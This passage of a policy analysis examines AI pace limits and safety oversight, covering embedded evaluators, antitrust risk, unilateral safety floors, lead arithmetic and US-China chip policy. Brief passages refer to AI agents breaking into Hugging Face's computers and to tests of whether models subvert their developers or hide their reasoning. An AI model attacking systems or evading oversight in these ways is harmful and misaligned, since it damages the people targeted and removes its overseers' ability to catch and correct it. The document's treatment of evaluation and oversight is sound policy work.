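An occasional auditor depends on the company to disclose what evidence exists. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days investigating at OpenAI, but the work took six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The investigators noticed gaps in the data and didn't receive a more complete set of transcripts until the last visit.

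Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this problem by staying inside the company. Amodei calls them the key step in making any promise about pace verifiable. Anthropic began embedding a METR team in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture.

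The last of these exclusions matters for pace limits because an evaluator who can't see a model's architecture would have trouble confirming that a company has not adopted a forbidden new design. The evaluator may still be able to judge how the model behaves.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. The company can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing part of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

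These terms followed a dispute over what evaluators could publish. People familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies worry that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators from working at another laboratory while embedded at one. That would protect secrets but make it harder to apply the same standard to every company.

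OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. The agreements are for short pilots, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to.

Apollo has the most substantial share of the work. Its team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to do so. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

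METR had proposed a broad survey but will instead look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers understand what happens inside their models. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, the check that matters most for enforcing a law.

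Both programmes could grow, and outsiders already see more than they did a year ago. The programmes' main weakness is that the companies choose the evaluators and can decline to invite them back. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the break-in, but acknowledged that they had considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents. That concern influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. An inspector with a legal right of entry would not need an invitation, and so would not have to weigh that risk.

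Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators need independence and should not, for example, own shares in the company they assess. Other industries go further. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and bank supervisors also work for public authorities. But even good access is of limited use if nobody acts on what the inspectors find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse concluded that supervisors had found weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

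### Errors, intrusion and cost

| | Compute cap | Limit on research | Safety standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical false alarm | Legal computing that looks like training | Ordinary computer science that resembles forbidden work | A safe model that fails a poor test |
| Typical missed violation | A hidden cluster or a misdescribed run | A small team, or a few AI agents, with one server | A dangerous model that passes |
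| Intrusiveness | Low for a high cap; spreads to small users as the cap falls | High for researchers, and possibly for anyone using a capable model | High, but only for the few frontier developers |
| Main cost | Sensors, secured clusters and perhaps replacement chips | Surveillance and lost research | Scarce experts and delayed releases |

A false alarm can mean that an inspector wrongly thinks a company broke the rule, or that the rule forbids something harmless. When records of compute use are good, a cap produces few false alarms of the first kind but possibly many of the second, because it also stops harmless training runs. Under a safety standard, the inspector has to judge whether the model is dangerous, so a mistake about the danger counts as an inspection error. Caps seem precise partly because they leave this difficult judgement to the legislators who choose the number.

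If inspectors miss a violation of a compute cap, evidence may still surface later, because the violator has to obtain chips, house them and keep people quiet, and each step leaves traces. But a company can comply with a safety standard in good faith and still release a dangerous model because neither it nor the evaluator knew what to test. Since there is no wrongdoer to find in that case, more inspectors would help only if they had better tests.

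Checking safety standards would probably cost less than checking a compute cap. Ten evaluators embedded at each of the five or so largest American developers would make a staff of about fifty. Checking a low worldwide cap would mean tracking millions of chips, and perhaps replacing those that inspectors could not trust. But governments can buy the sensors for checking a cap and train people to read them. Few people can judge a frontier model's safety, and the developers they would inspect also want to hire them.

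## What one country can adopt alone and what needs reciprocity

Rivals that make promises to each other need inspectors to check that they are kept. Such promises are easier to secure between companies than between countries, because Congress could order every American AI company to slow down on the same day, but nobody has the authority to order both the United States and China to do so.

### Companies under one law

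A company that slows down alone can fall behind its competitors, and Anthropic's own rules now reflect this risk. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it will use as its models improve, used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. It still delayed pretraining for six weeks in November, but did so voluntarily.

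Companies could instead agree to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal *per se*, without considering whether they did any good. Courts judge other agreements by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A promise to train smaller models or release them later looks a lot like a limit on output.

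A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of professional engineers barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978 and said that such arguments belong before Congress. An antitrust specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the decision arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against lost competition. European law carries a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

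On September 18, 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs rely heavily on Amodei's September essay and the approving replies that other company leaders posted the same day, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. This looks like thin evidence of an agreement, since the essay didn't say how much slower anyone should go. But the case was still pending in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. Antitrust plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses, so even a weak claim may make a company cautious.

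Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The headline refers to Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, who suspected the largest companies wanted protection from newcomers. Senator Hawley also ruled out an exemption. Altman said OpenAI did not need one to begin work on common safety requirements.

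Altman may be right about safety requirements. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials think existing law already allows genuine cooperation on safety. A 2014 government statement, for example, reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyber threats. But that statement does not settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or release dates. Companies can therefore make some progress towards a common safety floor by themselves, but a common limit on pace exposes them to much greater legal risk.

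A statute avoids the antitrust problem because a company that obeys Congress has not made an agreement with its rivals. It also binds every company, which an antitrust waiver would not. Even the plaintiffs in the September lawsuit said they did not object to the companies asking for regulation.

### Selling into a regulated market

A country can adopt a safety floor alone by making it a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, though its rules are largely about political content. The EU and China adopted these rules without waiting for each other or the United States.

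A condition of sale can also change what companies do in other countries. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect." A company that must meet a strict European standard may find it cheaper to meet that standard everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Whether this happens with AI depends on which precaution the law requires. If a developer must secure its systems before training, every customer gets a model produced under that rule, but a developer can switch on a filter for the model's answers in one country and leave it off in another.

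The company can also stay out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal model, which could handle images as well as text, in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation. This protected Europeans from any dangers in Meta's own service but also denied them its benefits, while Meta continued training.

American and Chinese developers have especially little to lose from the other country's sales rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, and many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so Americans can download the models without buying them. A law could forbid American businesses to use such a model unless it had passed a test, but the ban would be much harder to enforce against individuals. In November, the Trump administration was considering a milder rule that would require American companies to disclose their use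 of Chinese models, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

A country's sales rules don't cover a model that a foreign company uses only internally. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, no American sales rule would have applied to them, even though the computers they attacked belonged to an American company. Someone abroad could also use an untested foreign model to make a pathogen, and the disease could spread to countries with good safety laws.

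A government could also attach a pace limit to market access, for example by forbidding the sale of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A testing requirement makes the models sold in a country less likely to help its residents build a weapon, even if no other country adopts one. But a sales ban based on training compute would do little to slow the world's most capable systems unless the lost sales persuaded foreign developers to train smaller ones.

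### How long a lead lasts

A country that limits its own developers also lets rivals gain on them. Suppose its developers are L months ahead of a rival country's and both have advanced at the same pace, until a law cuts the leader to a fraction f of that pace. Each month the rival makes a full month of progress and the leader makes only f, so the lead shrinks by 1 − f months and disappears after L/(1 − f) months. For example, a six-month lead would last a year if the law halved the leader's pace.

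Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The table applies the formula to these three figures.

| Lead at the start | Leader stops completely | Leader at half pace | Leader at three-quarters pace | Total delay when the rival draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
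| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 7 months |
| 14 months | 14 months | 28 months | 56 months | 14 months |

The last column is the same at every speed. When the rival catches up, the leader is exactly L months behind its original schedule, whether it stopped at once or slowed gradually. A country acting alone can choose when to use its lead, but the size of the lead limits how long it can delay. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, and the average lead of seven months is well short of that.

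His proposed waiting period would use up a lead in the same way. If all progress stops during each wait, as Häggström generously assumes, a seven-month lead would run out during the fourth 60-day wait or the third 90-day wait.

Safety floors can shorten a lead too. A one-off delay of six weeks, like the one calculated earlier for a 20 percent increase in computing needs, would cut a seven-month lead to about five and a half months, with no further loss after that. A review that slowed development by a third would erase the lead in 21 months. So a country can adopt a floor alone without losing much of its lead only if the floor delays developers just once, or if rivals with laxer rules don't gain much from the extra time.

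The estimates of the lead are uncertain. Epoch AI's figure compares published models, and either side may have better unreleased ones. Chinese models are as capable as American ones by some measures, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). A model trained on another model's answers may also do better on familiar tests than on new problems.

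### Rivals that copy

The formula holds only if the rival keeps its old speed. More generally, if the rival advances at a fraction g of the leader's former pace, the lead lasts L/(g − f) months, and it never runs out if g is at most f.

If a rival copies the leader's models, the rival's pace (g) depends partly on the leader's (f). In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from leading AI models by distillation, The Korea Times reports. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the rival's progress comes from copying. When the leader drops to half pace, the copied half of the rival's progress also halves, so the rival falls to three-quarters pace. A seven-month lead then lasts 28 months instead of 14, and the leader's total delay is 14 months, which is within Amodei's range.

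This is the arithmetic behind the AI Futures Project's claim that slowing the leader also slows the follower. It probably overstates how much copying helps. The rival need not slow at once, because it can still copy models that the leader finished before slowing down. As it gets closer, it has less left to copy and must rely more on its own research.

A rival that only copied would never take the lead. It would stay seven months behind, although if the leader slowed to half pace, those seven months would contain half as much progress as before. Nobody has measured where Chinese developers fall between pure copying and complete independence.

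If the leader prevented all copying, the rival in the example would have only its own research and advance at half its old speed. The leader could then run at half pace indefinitely without its lead shrinking. Protection against theft is usually part of a safety floor, but here it also determines how strict a pace limit a country can sustain alone.

The rival might also speed up. If it advanced a quarter faster than before, perhaps because its own models had begun to do AI research, a leader at half pace would lose seven months of lead in a little over nine months. Recursive self-improvement makes this more likely and makes each month of lead more valuable.

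Opinions differ on how alarming it would be for the rival to catch up. Amodei believes a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Scher and colleagues expect superintelligence built by present methods to escape anyone's control, so which country builds it matters much less to them. Even so, a close race could lead both countries to skip precautions, as teams did in the model by Armstrong and colleagues when they knew a rival was near.

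### What Washington and Beijing had agreed by December 2026

Beijing at first reacted with hostility to Amodei's September essay, which combined a call for a slowdown with a request to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. On September 13 President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins," playing down calls for the government to slow AI.

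China was objecting to a proposal that would have preserved an American lead, so its reaction is poor evidence of how it would respond to an offer of equal limits. No American official had made such an offer.

Less than two weeks later, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The dialogue is called "super intelligence" because Trump prefers that term to "artificial intelligence", so the name does not imply that the talks cover only systems smarter than people.

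In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two countries would keep competing and that nobody should have illusions about their differences.

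After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA points out that this agreement appears in none of the written statements released after the talks. According to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control.

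Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", explaining, "Problem is, it may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. The announcement was a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails. But he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

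An incident channel is a weak disclosure rule between states, and an exchange of testing methods could help the United States and China write similar safety floors. Neither government had publicly accepted a limit on the pace of its own developers. A Taiwanese scholar quoted in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* thought Xi's goal for the summits was to keep talking and avoid commitments. If so, further meetings would be weak evidence that a pace limit was coming.

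### Limits that wait for a rival

A legislature could pass a pace limit now that takes effect only when a rival adopts the same limit. If the rival refused, the limit would not put the country's lead at risk. Lawmakers who oppose a slowdown because China would not join would have to say whether they have any other objection, much as Mowshowitz asked Amodei to do.

If a rule takes effect only once every important rival has joined, any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, written in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, and the United States and China are among the countries that have signed but not ratified it.

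The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, set an easier condition for taking effect. It needed ratification by at least eleven countries that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, and it took effect in 1989. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join. An AI agreement could similarly deny chips to countries that stayed out. But two countries have most of the leading AI developers, so if either stayed out, the agreement would leave many of those developers outside its limits.

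The test-ban treaty has been useful even though it has not taken effect. Its members have built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. A conditional AI law could likewise pay for chip registers and sensors immediately, so that inspectors would be ready if a rival country agreed.

Someone would also have to decide when the condition had been met. A rival can quickly pass a law and then ignore it. But requiring proof of compliance would delay the limit, because methods of verification between states do not yet work well. A government could begin with promises that require little sacrifice. The Indian Express reports that Amodei suggests a joint ban on AI help with biological weapons and a shared requirement to test powerful models before release, with an agreed speed limit on recursive self-improvement as a more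 ambitious step.

### Chip controls

A country can slow a rival down instead of waiting for it to accept a limit. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These controls are meant to lower g in the formula. If they held China to three-quarters of its former pace, the United States could slow to three-quarters of its own and keep its lead indefinitely.

In practice the controls have been loose. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to Lau and colleagues. If those chips performed like H100s, they could complete about thirty simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each in 100 days. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says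 it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department issued a rule against this on November 16, and it took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China was ordering few because it was trying to build its own. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump, by contrast, told reporters that if America would not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves."

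They may both be right, over different periods. Chip controls could slow China for a few years and also give it a strong reason to build a chip industry that makes later controls useless. A slowdown that depended on chip controls would therefore have to come fairly soon.

Controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, and the two countries' trade truce was already fragile. Amodei argues instead that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. But he fears that misaligned agents could cause enormous damage within six to twelve months. If he is right about that, an agreement in three to five years would come too late to prevent that damage, and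 American companies would have to slow down before China had promised anything.

The controls might be more useful as something to trade. The United States could offer to relax them in return for a limit on Chinese training runs, though each chip it sold would increase the danger if China broke the agreement. Congress may remove this option. Lawmakers want to attach the revised AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill. As Lau and colleagues describe it, the Act would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

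### Slowing within the lead

Anthropic's revised policy makes a pause depend on a company's lead. A country can do the same, and its lead over its rivals is usually longer than any one company's. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of the next one and seven months ahead of China. If that company stops alone, an American competitor catches up in two months, but if a law stops all the American companies, it takes seven months for a Chinese company to catch up. A domestic pace limit can thus add several months for safety work without any foreign agreement.

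AI companies have no reliable legal way to limit their pace by themselves, because antitrust law stands in the way of a joint promise to slow down. They could try to escape a national limit by moving their training abroad, but the US government controls the export of the chips they would need. Trump also said in November that he would penalise American companies that try to build data centres outside the country. He wanted to keep the investment at home, but the penalties would also make a domestic pace limit harder to avoid.

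A cautious legislature would probably preserve part of the lead, for example by suspending the limit if the estimated lead fell below three months. That would leave four of the seven months to use, enough for eight months at half pace. Officials would need a reliable estimate of China's progress, including its unpublished models, and developers who disliked the limit would have a strong incentive to exaggerate how close China was.

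A country can use each month of its lead only once, so it also has to choose when to slow down. If time is most valuable late in the takeoff, as the AI Futures Project argues, a country with a seven-month lead should protect it now, by securing model weights and preventing distillation, and save most of the delay for later. But the lead may shrink before then, or nobody may recognise the right moment until it has passed.
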